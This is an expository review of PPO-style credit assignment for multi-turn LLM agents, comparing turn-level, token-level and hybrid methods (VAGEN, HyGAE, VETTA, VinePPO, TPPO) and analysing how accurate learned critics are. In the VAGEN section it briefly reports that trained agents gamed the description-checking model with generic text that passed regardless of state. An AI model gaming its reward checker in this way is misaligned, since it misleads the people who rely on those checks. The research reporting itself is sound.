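MT-PPO, described in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025), adds rewards at the end of individual turns, for example for a useful search. Each reward enters the TD residual of the turn's last token. The critic still estimates values for individual tokens rather than whole turns.

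The geometric mean in ST-PPO gives all tokens in a response the same ratio. As a side effect, the gradient gives each token the average of the response's unclipped token advantages. Suppose the critic's value is about 0.71 before each of the first 60 tokens of the polyester response and about 0.26 before each of the last 40. With γ = λ = 1, every token then gets an advantage of about −0.53.

This average also gives more weight to later tokens. The last token affects the final reward, which enters all 100 advantages in the average, while the first token affects only its own advantage in expectation, because an accurate critic already accounts for it in every later value. The turn-level variant therefore does not follow the ordinary policy gradient, even at the first update on a batch.

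Li, Elmahdy and colleagues tested turn-level ratios on questions that the agent answers with a search engine. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over five runs, turn-level ratios gave a higher success rate and smaller gradients than token-level ratios. This comparison is better controlled than the one by Li and colleagues, since only the ratio changed and the runs were repeated. It shows that the choice of ratio can affect results even without a turn-level critic.

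Both versions collapsed with Qwen2.5-7B. In one token-level run, the critic's advantages began to vary widely between steps 250 and 300, the share of valid search calls fell, and the gradient grew sharply. Most of the clipped tokens were formatting symbols such as angle brackets. Once the actor stopped writing these correctly, its search calls failed and training collapsed.

This collapse limits what the Sokoban results can show about stability. Li and colleagues trained their 7B model for 100 steps and their smaller models for 200, so their runs ended before the step at which it occurred. The tasks differ, and the step counts are not directly comparable, but the collapse shows that a critic does not guarantee stable training.

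To prevent the collapse, Li, Elmahdy and colleagues divided the whole update by a measure of how much the clipped tokens would have contributed to it, so a batch with many extreme tokens moves the actor less. A revised version of the paper sets a minimum of 1 for the divisor, since dividing by a smaller number would enlarge the update.

S-PPO combines the correction with token-level ratios, and ST-PPO combines it with turn-level ratios. In three trials on two question sets, neither collapsed, while GRPO and ordinary token-level PPO did. Turn-level ratios without the correction had also failed at this size. The correction therefore seems to account for the stability, and the turn-level ratio was neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

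Both corrected methods clipped fewer tokens than token-level PPO, which Li, Elmahdy and colleagues take as a sign of more reliable training. Li and colleagues gave the opposite interpretation when their method clipped more. A clipping rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the method computes the ratio, so it is weak evidence of stability in either paper.

On five medical question sets, ST-PPO raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B to 49.9%, compared with 45.4% for token-level PPO. Before either kind of training, the model scored 48.0% when prompted to reason step by step without a search engine. Most of ST-PPO's advantage on these questions therefore comes from avoiding the loss of accuracy that occurred with token-level PPO.

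## Combining credit for turns with credit for tokens

Turn-PPO penalizes the tokens after a mistake as heavily as the mistake itself, while token-level PPO depends on a critic that can estimate the value of unfinished responses. Three methods that appeared between October 2025 and October 2026 compute advantages for both turns and tokens and use them in a single PPO update. VAGEN passes each turn's advantage down to the tokens of that turn. HyGAE averages the two advantages. VETTA uses the turn's advantage as the average for the response and lets the advantages of individual tokens vary around it. All three keep a separate probability ratio for each token.

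### VAGEN: passing a turn's credit down to its tokens

*VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter VLM on visual tasks that last two to four turns. Before each action, the agent describes what it sees and predicts what will happen next. The basic method adds up the task rewards of a rollout and places the sum at the last token, so a wrong description in the first turn gets no feedback of its own. Bi-Level GAE allows rewards at the end of each turn and runs GAE twice.

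The first pass goes backwards over the turns:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma_{\text{turn}} V^{\text{end}}_{t+1} - V^{\text{end}}_t, \qquad A^{\text{turn}}_t = \delta_t + \gamma_{\text{turn}}\lambda_{\text{turn}} A^{\text{turn}}_{t+1}$$

Here V^end_t is the critic's value at the end of response t. The second pass goes backwards over the tokens of each response, setting the last token's advantage to A^turn_t and applying the usual token-level recursion to the earlier tokens.

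Turn-PPO computes a turn's advantage using the value before the response, whereas VAGEN's first pass uses the value after it. The later value already reflects the quality of the response, so VAGEN's "turn advantage" mainly measures what happened afterwards. The second pass adds the effect of the response itself.

In the shopping episode, suppose the critic's value is 0.25 at the end of the response that opens the polyester shirt and 0 at the end of the purchase. With every γ and λ set to 1, the polyester response has a turn advantage of −0.25. The second pass adds the changes in value within the response:

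| Token in the second response | Calculation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| First token after the choice of the polyester shirt | −0.25 + (0.25 − 0.27) | −0.27 |
| First token after the list of cotton shirts | −0.25 + (0.25 − 0.72) | −0.72 |
| First token | −0.25 + (0.25 − 0.70) | −0.70 |

Token-level PPO gave the same advantages at the last three points. If the first pass had used the value before the response, as Turn-PPO does, the turn advantage would have been −0.70 and the first token would have received −1.15, which counts the mistake twice.

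Bi-Level GAE therefore differs from ordinary token-level GAE mainly when γ or λ is below 1. With λ = 0.95 at both levels, γ = 1 and responses of 100 tokens, a surprise five turns later reaches the last token of the current response with a weight of 0.77, compared with practically zero under token-level GAE. But the second pass shrinks this signal at every token, and only about 0.5% of the surprise reaches the first token, so the token-level λ must be close to 1 for later turns to affect the whole response.

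The full VAGEN system scored 0.82 on average over five tasks, compared with 0.76 for the basic version. This gain cannot be credited to Bi-Level GAE alone, because the full system also rewards accurate descriptions and predictions, which another language model checks against the true state. Bi-Level GAE was the only addition in the drawing task, where the agent writes code to reproduce an image, and the score rose from 0.78 to 0.79.

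In training curves for the separate components, Wang and colleagues found that Bi-Level GAE alone brought significant but inconsistent gains. It could make training unstable when intermediate rewards were sparse or inaccurate. Agents trained with it were also especially prone to exploit the model that checked their descriptions, by writing generic text that passed the check in almost any state.

### HyGAE: averaging the two advantages

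HyGAE, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in July 2026, computes the turn-level and token-level advantages separately and takes a weighted average:

$$A_{t,i} = w A^{\text{turn}}_t + (1-w) A^{\text{tok}}_{t,i}$$

The default weight w is 0.5. With γ = λ = 1, the polyester response has a turn-level advantage of −0.70, and the tokens after the mistake have a token-level advantage of −0.27. HyGAE gives these tokens an advantage of about −0.49, a smaller penalty than the turn-level advantage alone would give. Since both advantages have the same expected gradient in theory, mixing them should not change the objective.

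One critic supplies the values for both calculations. It needs a training target before every token, but turn-level GAE produces only one return per turn. Zhang and colleagues therefore carry the turn's return back to each token, add the discounted token rewards from the rest of the response, and average the result with the token-level return, again using weight w. As printed, the formula counts the environment's reward twice if the token rewards include it. The formula makes sense if the token rewards are only the small penalties for moving away from the initial model.

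Zhang and colleagues tested HyGAE on five visual environments with the same 3-billion-parameter model as VAGEN. The maximum episode length ranged from three to seven turns. The table shows success rates averaged over the tasks in each environment.

| Environment | Turn-level PPO | Token-level PPO | HyGAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes) | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
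| Navigation in a simulated home | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Primitive Skill (moving objects with a robot arm) | 0.25 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| VIRL (following directions in street photographs) | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.86 |

HyGAE's reported average of 91% gives equal weight to ten tasks, four of which belong to Primitive Skill. Token-level PPO averages 81% on the same basis. If each environment counts equally, HyGAE averages 87% and token-level PPO 74%. More than half of the ten-point lead in the task average comes from one VIRL task with 32 test routes, where HyGAE completed about 23 and token-level PPO about five.

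The comparison with turn-level PPO is weaker. On the four environments that the two papers share, the scores for turn-level PPO, GRPO and basic VAGEN are identical to those in *VAGEN*, so Zhang and colleagues apparently copied them instead of rerunning the methods. They also compared HyGAE with basic VAGEN rather than full VAGEN. On the eight shared tasks, basic VAGEN averages 0.82, full VAGEN 0.88 and HyGAE 0.92. HyGAE's lead over full VAGEN, the best earlier result, is much smaller than its lead over basic VAGEN, although full VAGEN had the benefit of an extra reward.

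Varying the weight w gave an uneven pattern:

| Weight on the turn level | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Primitive Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tokens only) | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 (turns only) | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

An equal mixture was best in all three environments. But success on Primitive Skill dropped from 0.98 to 0.73 at a weight of 0.25, recovered at 0.5 and dropped again at 0.75, which would be unexpected if averaging steadily improved the training signal. An agent that mastered three of the four tasks and always failed the fourth would score close to 0.73, so chance differences between training runs may explain the dips. The last row also matches the turn-level scores in *VAGEN*, so it may come from a different training setup.

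The evidence for Sokoban is better because it comes from repeated runs. Token-level PPO reached a success rate of 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.21 across runs, while HyGAE reached 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.07. The average seems to make training on this puzzle more successful and more consistent.

Zhang and colleagues also tested variants of the method on Sokoban. Training collapsed when they used the turn's return as the critic target for every token in the turn, and also when they removed the critic. It made little difference whether the turn's reward included the small token penalties, or whether the turn-level advantage used one baseline for the whole turn or a separate one for each token.

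### VETTA: varying credit around the turn's advantage

In HyGAE, the token-level advantages can change the average credit of a response as well as its distribution among the tokens. VETTA, which Chen and colleagues introduced in October 2026, separates these two roles. The turn-level advantage sets the average, and the token-level advantages determine only how each token differs from it:

$$A_{t,i} = A^{\text{turn}}_t + \alpha\big(A^{\text{tok}}_{t,i} - \bar A^{\text{tok}}_t\big)$$

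The bar marks the average over the tokens of the response, and α sets the size of the differences. For a response of three tokens with a turn-level advantage of +0.2 and α = 1, the calculation is:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level advantage | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| After subtracting the average | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| VETTA | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
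| Plain addition | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

Plain addition shifts the whole response from 0.2 to 0.3, because the token-level advantages also contain an estimate of how good the response was. VETTA removes this second estimate.

Each of the critic's two outputs learns from the returns at its own level. The loss averages turn errors and token errors separately before adding them, so the tokens do not dominate the loss because they are far more numerous.

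VETTA uses γ = λ = 1 for tokens, so a single reward at the end of the task contributes equally to every token-level advantage. Subtracting the response's average advantage removes this reward and leaves the average value over the response minus the value before the token. All the variation in advantages within a response therefore comes from the critic's estimates.

In the shopping example, suppose the critic's value is 0.71 before each of the first 60 tokens of the polyester response and 0.26 before each of the last 40. The average is 0.53, and the turn-level advantage is −0.69 with VETTA's turn settings of γ = λ = 0.95. With α = 1, the tokens up to the mistake get an advantage of −0.87 and the later ones get −0.42. With α = 3, the setting for WebShop, they get −1.23 and +0.12. The positive advantage makes the end of a bad response more probable, given that the agent has already made the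 mistake. Chen and colleagues mention another method, FACTOR, which spreads a turn's credit over its tokens with weights that are never negative, so no token's credit can have the opposite sign to the turn's.

Unlike HyGAE's average, the rule also changes the expected update. A good or bad token affects the critic's values for the rest of the response, and VETTA includes these values in the average it uses for that token. With exact values and a fixed response length L, token i contributes to the expected gradient as if its own advantage were multiplied by 1 + α(L − i)/L. The method therefore gives earlier tokens more weight. For α = 3, the first token of a long response counts about four times as much as the last. Good tokens still become more probable because all the factors are positive.

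Individual token advantages can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues give an example from a successful ALFWorld rollout. In the command that picks up a book from a desk, "take" gets an adjustment of +0.18 and "from" gets −0.70. The adjustment for "from" is negative because the critic's value just before it was above the average for the response, and the word's own effect appears only in later values. It does not mean that "from" was a poor choice. Chen and colleagues caution that these differences do not show what would happen if the agent replaced a single token.

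### Results and the two meanings of "token-level PPO"

Comparisons with token-level PPO are hard to read because the name covers two different baselines. Both have a value, an advantage and a probability ratio for each token, but they connect the turns differently:

- **PPO within responses** copies the reward of the whole episode to the last token of every response. It then runs GAE separately inside each response.
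- **PPO across turns**, which Chen and colleagues call PPO*, places each reward at the turn where it occurred. It runs GAE over the whole rollout and skips the environment's text.

If the only reward comes at the end and γ = λ = 1, both versions give each token the final reward minus the critic's value. When either parameter is below 1, the version within responses credits an early turn as if the final reward had arrived immediately, while the version across turns reduces that credit with every token in between.

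With a 7B actor on WebShop, PPO within responses succeeded in 68.7% of tasks and PPO across turns in 74.8%. The lower figure comes from the paper that introduced GiGPO, a critic-free method, so other differences in training may contribute to the gap. A third baseline, the "Vanilla-PPO" of Wang and colleagues, also trains the actor to predict the environment's text. It averaged 0.26 over their tasks, compared with 0.76 for basic VAGEN, which leaves that text out of the loss.

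Chen and colleagues trained Turn-PPO and PPO across turns themselves. At 7B, Turn-PPO reached 94.3% on ALFWorld, compared with 95.5% for VETTA. On WebShop, the strongest single-level method was PPO across turns, with 74.8% compared with VETTA's 76.0%. With a 1.5B actor, Turn-PPO again beat PPO across turns on ALFWorld but did slightly worse on WebShop. Neither level of credit was best on both benchmarks, and VETTA's main advantage at 7B is that it did well on both.

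VETTA's lead over the strongest alternative on each benchmark is small. GiGPO reached 75.2% on WebShop, 0.8 points below VETTA. With 500 test tasks, a success rate near 75% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, not counting variation between training runs. On ALFWorld, VETTA leads Turn-PPO by 1.2 points, and the standard error with 140 tasks is about 1.8 points. VETTA's lead was larger at 1.5B, where it reached 91.9% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 86.1% and 67.4% for GiGPO, the strongest alternative on both.

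The results on the two other benchmarks favor turn-level credit more clearly. Sokoban used a 3B vision-language model and ScienceWorld a 7B text model.

| Success rate | GRPO | GiGPO | PPO across turns | Turn-PPO | VETTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, reward only for solving the puzzle | 28.7% | 63.8% | 35.4% | 78.1% | 84.9% |
| Sokoban, with intermediate rewards | 60.9% | 47.7% | 29.2% | 78.7% | 80.7% |
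| ScienceWorld | 38.1% | 40.2% | 40.6% | 50.7% | 52.2% |

In all three rows, Turn-PPO accounts for most of VETTA's lead over PPO across turns. The token-level adjustment adds another 1.5 to 6.8 points.

These Sokoban results contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, who reported 0.38 for turn-level PPO and 0.59 for token-level PPO. Both papers used the same base model and six-by-six puzzles with one box. However, Zhang and colleagues allowed only three turns of up to three moves each, while Chen and colleagues allowed 15 turns. The two papers also used different implementations of the turn-level baseline. Longer episodes may favor turn-level credit, but without a test that changes only the number of turns, it remains uncertain which level works better on Sokoban.

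### Which parts of VETTA matter

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of assigning credit on WebShop with the 1.5B model. All six used the same small critic and the same PPO update for the actor. In four of them, the critic learned both kinds of value, and these four differed only in the actor's advantage.

| Actor's advantage | Values the critic learned | Success | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
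| Turn plus centred token (VETTA) | Both | 72.8% | 83.6 |
| Turn plus token, plain addition | Both | 55.0% | 79.0 |
| Token only | Both | 67.4% | 84.9 |
| Turn only | Both | 59.8% | 74.5 |
| Turn only | Turn | 68.0% | 84.5 |
| Token only | Token | 44.8% | 56.8 |

The first two rows differ only in whether the response's average is subtracted, and subtracting it raised success by 17.8 points. Both rows use α = 3, which in plain addition also triples the unwanted shift, so the token-level advantages largely determine the credit of the whole response. Plain addition might have done better with a smaller α, but Chen and colleagues did not test one for this rule.

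The simplest alternative, a critic that learns only turn-level values, reached 68.0% success. VETTA's 4.8-point gain over it is less certain than its gain over plain addition. The turn-only version had a slightly higher task score, which gives partial credit for a product that meets some of the requirements, but success is the fairer measure because training rewarded only complete matches.

In the last four rows, learning both values did not consistently help. It raised the token-only actor from 44.8% to 67.4% but lowered the turn-only actor from 68.0% to 59.8%. Turn-level targets may improve the shared network while token-level targets interfere with it. The differences could also be due to chance, since each row comes from one training run.

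The error ranges in *VETTA* cannot settle this question. For most results, Chen and colleagues trained one model and tested it three times, sampling its words at random each time. The ranges therefore show how much one trained agent varies between attempts, not how much a second training run would differ. The ablation has only one attempt per model. Zhang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 21 points across their Sokoban runs, which suggests that training runs can differ far more than repeated attempts by one agent.

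The best α also depended heavily on the benchmark:

| α | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.9% | 59.7% |
| 2 | 89.1% | 65.7% |
| 3 | 79.8% | 73.8% |

On WebShop, VETTA with α = 1 or 2 scored below the turn-only version's 68.0%. The α setting was 0.25 for ScienceWorld, compared with 3 for WebShop. Chen and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld gives clear signals of progress after each turn, while WebShop depends more on individual decisions within a response. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it does not tell a trainer which α to use for a new task. If they chose α using the same test scores they report, the main results slightly overstate VETTA's performance.

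### One small critic for two kinds of value

Sharing the network between the two values improved the results with the 1.5B actor. VETTA's critic reached 93.6% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop in a single test of each model. Two separate critics of the same depth reached 89.3% and 58.4%. A shared critic with one output for both values, which resembles HyGAE's critic, reached 91.4% and 65.0%.

VETTA needs two outputs because it discounts turn-level and token-level values differently, even though both describe the same position in the text just before a response. For example, a guaranteed reward of 10 that arrives ten turns later has a turn-level value of about 6 and a token-level value of 10, and a single output cannot match both. Zhang and colleagues avoid this conflict in their theory by matching the discounts.

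A critic can also have separate value outputs for levels of a task above the turn. According to Chen and colleagues, *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared critic with two value outputs, one for planning subgoals and one for carrying out actions. VETTA's outputs instead correspond to complete responses and individual tokens.

To make the critic cheaper, Chen and colleagues copied only the first layers of the language model from which the actor starts. A language model processes text through a stack of similar layers, called Transformer blocks, and the 1.5B model has 28. They compared critics with 2, 8 and 28 blocks, all of which they continued to train. The two-block critic produced the highest average success on both ALFWorld and WebShop, and it greatly reduced the time spent on the critic:

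| | ALFWorld, 28 blocks | ALFWorld, 2 blocks | WebShop, 28 blocks | WebShop, 2 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic time per training step | 152.0 s | 19.7 s | 92.2 s | 7.9 s |
| Share of the whole step | 25.6% | 3.8% | 27.8% | 4.3% |

Critic time fell by 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop. The ALFWorld figure is more reliable because the two WebShop runs used different machines. On both benchmarks, the critic originally took only about a quarter of each step, which limits the effect on total training time. It now takes about 4% of a step, so its running time is no longer much of a reason to remove it.

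It is less clear why a smaller critic should train a better actor. It may be less likely to overfit the 128 rollouts that VETTA collects for each update. The early layers may also be enough to recognize progress in environments whose text follows a fixed format. Neither explanation necessarily applies to larger models or to tasks such as debugging a large program, where a critic has to understand long and varied text. The actors in all three papers have at most 7 billion parameters, and the depth test used only the 1.5B model.

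Chen and colleagues judged the critics by the success of the actors trained with them. They did not compare the critics' predicted values with the average outcomes of many rollouts from the same point. The two-block critic may therefore predict success more accurately than the 28-block critic, or its errors may do less harm to the actor's training.

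## How accurate learned critics are

The most direct tests of critics' predictions come from mathematics, where researchers can resume a half-finished solution from the same point as often as they like. In these tests, a critic can be accurate by one definition of accuracy and fail by another.

### Three kinds of accuracy

A critic's values can be right on average, rank states in the right order, and move in the right direction as a task proceeds. The table compares two hypothetical critics on the shopping episode and on a much harder request.

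| State | True value | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt request, before the search | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Shirt request, before the choice of a shirt | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Shirt request, before the purchase | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Harder request, at the start | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Critic A's values are all 0.2 too high, but their order and the changes between them are correct. Critic B's average is almost right and it rates the harder request correctly, but both of its changes within the shopping episode are in the wrong direction.

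A critic can get a high summary score without distinguishing helpful turns from unhelpful ones within a task. Suppose true values vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3 and within a task with a standard deviation of 0.1. A critic that predicts only each task's average success rate then explains 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01) = 90% of the variance in values, but gives no information about which turn helped.

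Training methods need different kinds of accuracy from a critic. CHAI and Digi-Q choose among responses to the same history, so the critic must rank those responses correctly, but an error that is the same for all of them does no harm. Credit within a rollout depends on whether the critic's value rises or falls from one turn to the next. With γ = λ = 1, each advantage is the final reward minus the critic's value. In the failed shopping episode, critic B therefore gives the search −0.45, the choice of shirt −0.40 and the purchase −0.50, so the smallest penalty goes to the choice of shirt, which was the actual mistake.

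### When a wrong value misleads the actor

Write the critic's value as the true value plus an error, V̂(s) = V(s) + e(s). With λ = 1 and γ = 1, the estimated advantage is

$$\hat A = G - \hat V(s) = \big(G - V(s)\big) - e(s)$$

The error depends only on the state, so its contribution to the expected gradient in that state is proportional to

$$e(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s) = e(s)\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = e(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

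Even critic B therefore leaves the average update unchanged. It does add noise. Since G − V(s) averages to zero in every state, the typical squared size of the advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A^2] = \mathbb{E}\big[(G-V)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}[e^2]$$

An error of a given size adds proportionally more when the outcome is nearly certain. If the true chance of success is 0.5, the first term is 0.25, and an error of 0.2 adds 0.04, or 16%. If the chance is 0.95, the first term is 0.0475, and the same error adds 84%.

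PPO weakens the guarantee slightly because, after the first gradient step on a batch, clipping removes some actions from the average and the error no longer cancels exactly over the remaining actions.

With λ below 1, the advantage also contains the critic's errors at later states:

$$\hat A_t = \hat A_t^{\text{exact}} - e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lambda^{k-1}e(s_{t+k})$$

Here Â^exact is the GAE estimate with exact values, and n is the number of states between the current one and the end. The action affects which states come later, so the last term does not average out, and the update is biased. The weights in that term add up to 1 − λⁿ. At λ = 0.95, this sum is about 10% when two more turns follow and over 99% when 100 more tokens follow, so the same λ relies on the critic far more when steps are tokens than when they are turns.

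Even a constant critic error can bias the comparison between actions. If the critic is 0.2 too high everywhere and λ = 0, buying now looks 0.2 worse than it should relative to continuing to browse. This happens because buying ends the episode, so there is no later state with an inflated value to offset the inflated value of the current state.

*Le Critique* advises against a lower λ for language models because of this bias, and its experiments use λ = 1 for both the actor and the critic. ArCHer lacks this protection because its actor learns from a predicted Q, whose error depends directly on the response.

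### Comparing a critic with sampled outcomes

To test a critic, researchers stop a rollout partway, let the same actor continue from there many times, and average the rewards. They then compare this Monte Carlo value with the critic's prediction. On math problems, they can continue a rollout just by feeding the unfinished text back to the model.

The reference value is itself an estimate. When the true value is 0.5, an average over 256 continuations has a standard error of about 0.03. With 128 continuations, the standard error is 0.044, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.06. So the test can detect a step that ruins a solution, but it misses small changes in value.

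Explained variance is a cheaper measure, because it compares the critic with the rollouts that training has already produced:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G-\hat V)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}$$

A constant prediction scores 0, and a critic that adds more noise than information scores below 0. An exact critic usually scores well below 1, because a single outcome is partly luck. If true values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, a success-or-failure reward has a variance of 0.25, and the best possible score is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. Constant errors don't change the score, so critic A scores the same as an exact critic.

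### VinePPO: sampled values in place of a critic

The best-known test of this kind, from 2024, is in *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025). *VinePPO* examined PPO critics for the models RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on school and competition mathematics. It split each solution into reasoning steps and computed reference values from 256 continuations per step.

By the usual measure, the critics looked healthy, with an explained variance between 0.7 and 0.9. This version of the measure uses the Monte Carlo values instead of single returns, so an exact critic would score close to 1. For the 7B model on competition problems, the more detailed tests gave a worse picture:

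- **Level:** the share of predictions within 0.05 of the reference started low and rose to about 65%. The critic often gave high values to solutions that were almost certain to fail, and low values to ones that were almost certain to succeed.
- **Ranking:** the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training it did little better than chance, which is 20%.
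- **Position:** errors grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so memorization is enough there, while later steps are more varied.

A critic that mainly reflects problem difficulty would produce this combination of high explained variance and poor ranking. The poor ranking is probably not due to the five steps being equally good, because small samples of continuations were enough to identify the best one reliably.

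VinePPO uses such samples during training. At the start of every reasoning step, the current actor generates nine extra continuations, and their average reward replaces the critic's value estimate. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step receives that advantage. The actor is not trained directly on these continuations.

VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO with both models on both sets of problems. Generating the continuations made each training step slower, but training needed far fewer steps:

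| Competition problems | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, time per step | 80 s | 312 s |
| VinePPO, time per step | 380 s | 583 s |
| Steps VinePPO needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times fewer | 2.8 times fewer |
| Time VinePPO needed to match it | 3.0 times less | 1.5 times less |

The figures for the smaller model are slightly inconsistent, since taking one-ninth as many steps, each almost five times as long, would save about half the time, not two-thirds. VinePPO was faster either way, and it also avoided the 112 GB of GPU memory needed to train a 7B critic. Increasing the number of continuations per step from one to three and then to nine improved accuracy each time, even for the same total training time.

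VinePPO's lead over PPO overstates the damage from the critic's errors. Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the whole gain to better value estimates, because only the advantage calculation differed between the two methods. But VinePPO's calculation also reduced sampling noise. Their PPO used λ = 1, so each advantage depends on the outcome of one complete rollout, which has a variance of 0.25 at a success rate of 0.5. Even an exact critic would not have removed this noise. VinePPO instead uses the difference between two averages of nine continuations, which has a variance of about 0.06 at the same success rate. Its advantages would therefore have been less noisy than those of PPO with a perfect critic.

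### TPPO: does the critic notice a mistake?

To measure the direction of change, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with PPO and paused training at five points. At each pause, the actor wrote eight solutions to each of 64 problems. The researchers then sampled 128 continuations from each of nine points in every solution, from 10% to 90% of its length. They sampled 5.9 million continuations in total, including those for the same tests of their own method.

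Sign accuracy is how often the critic's value and the Monte Carlo value moved in the same direction between neighbouring points. It was 50.34% at the first test and 45.91% at the last, so by the end, reversing the critic's predictions would have given slightly better results.

In one response, the actor incorrectly writes that an equation has only one solution. The Monte Carlo value falls by 0.992 over that passage, from near-certain success to near-certain failure, while the critic's value rises by 0.036.

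Sampling noise lowers these percentages somewhat. In at least a third of the intervals counted, the Monte Carlo value changed by no more than one standard error, so the direction of the change was partly random. But noise cannot be the main problem, since leaving out such intervals barely helped the standard critics in a later test.

TPPO, short for Tracking-Value PPO, changes how the critic computes its values. The method starts from Bayes' rule. Suppose the shopping agent has a 0.7 chance of success before it chooses a shirt. It opens the polyester shirt in 6% of the rollouts that will succeed and in 56% of those that will fail. After it opens that shirt, the chance of success is

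$$\frac{0.7\times 0.06}{0.7\times 0.06 + 0.3\times 0.56} = 0.2$$

The same update is an addition in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. The log-odds start at 0.85 and the choice adds log(0.06/0.56) = −2.23, which gives −1.39, or a 0.2 chance of success. Each later token adds its own amount.

A standard critic outputs a separate value at each position. TPPO's critic outputs an increment f at each position and adds up all the increments so far:

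$$\hat V_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f(s_i)\Big)$$

The function σ converts log-odds back into a probability. Both designs can represent the same values, and both learn only from the final outcome. Their learning signals differ because each increment affects every later value, so its gradient sums the errors at all of those positions. The learned increments are not guaranteed to match the true ones from Bayes' rule.

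To compare the designs fairly, Wang and colleagues kept the actor fixed and trained only the critics:

| Critic | Training loss | Sign accuracy | Sign accuracy, changes above one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Squared error | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Standard | Cross-entropy | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| TPPO | Cross-entropy | 52.7% | 53.9% |

The 95% intervals for both standard critics include 50%, so neither was clearly better than chance. The interval for TPPO's critic, 51.7% to 53.8%, is entirely above 50%, but this critic still got almost half of the directions wrong.

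When the actor trained as well, TPPO had a much larger effect. Average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems rose from 34.6% with PPO to 41.6% with Qwen3-4B-Base, a gain of 7.0 points, and from 37.5% to 45.9% with Qwen3-8B-Base, a gain of 8.4. The error ranges for the critics account for the sampling of solutions but not for differences between training runs. However, TPPO also beat PPO with several other models, including Llama-3.2-3B by 3.6 points and Qwen3-4B by 10.1, so a lucky run probably doesn't explain the gains.

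### What a two-point gain can explain

The gain looks less trivial when measured against chance. The standard critic with cross-entropy was 0.7 points above 50%, while TPPO's critic was 2.7 points above. The gap widened when the actors trained, to between 3.9 and 6.8 points over the last four tests. Much of that gap came from PPO's decline, and TPPO's sign accuracy was still only about 52.7% at the final test.

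Sign accuracy also counts every interval equally, even though identifying the few steps that decide a solution matters far more than getting the direction right where the value barely changes. TPPO might do especially well on those decisive steps, but testing this would require weighting each interval by the size of its change. Excluding the noisiest intervals raised TPPO's accuracy by only 1.2 points.

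The main experiments used λ = 1, which makes it harder to attribute the gains to direction alone. At this setting, errors in level and errors in direction both only add noise, in proportion to the square of their size. A critic could therefore reduce the noise a great deal by estimating the level accurately, even if its estimates of direction hardly improved.

Some evidence suggests that TPPO and the cross-entropy loss make the level of the critic's values more accurate. On competition problems outside the training set, TPPO's values had a smaller average error than PPO's at every position tested, and more of them fell within 0.05 of the Monte Carlo values. With a fixed actor, the cross-entropy loss barely changed the standard critic's sign accuracy, but a PPO run with that loss trained a better actor than ordinary PPO, so sign accuracy does not capture everything that matters for training.

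Wang and colleagues offer another measure as evidence that TPPO assigns credit better than PPO. They recompute each advantage with the Monte Carlo value in place of the critic's and check whether its sign stays the same. Over the last four tests, the signs matched 15 to 20 points more often for TPPO than for PPO.

This measure says little about the critic, however. With λ = 1 and a reward of 0 or 1, any value strictly between 0 and 1 gives a positive advantage after a success and a negative one after a failure. TPPO's values always lie in that range. Its advantage can therefore disagree with the reference only where the reference is exactly zero, which happens when all the sampled continuations end like the original solution. A standard critic can also disagree by predicting a value outside the range. PPO's actor reached such settled points more often, as the share of intervals in which the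 Monte Carlo value changed at all shows:

| Training step | TPPO's lead in advantage sign agreement | TPPO's lead in share of intervals with a change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 200 | 15.3 points | 13.8 points |
| 300 | 16.6 points | 14.8 points |
| 400 | 19.9 points | 19.8 points |
| 500 | 19.4 points | 19.0 points |

The two columns are nearly equal, so the lead in sign agreement probably reflects a difference between the actors. Cosine similarity is more informative because it takes the sizes of the advantages into account. By this measure, TPPO was slightly worse at step 100 and better by 0.05 to 0.12 afterwards.

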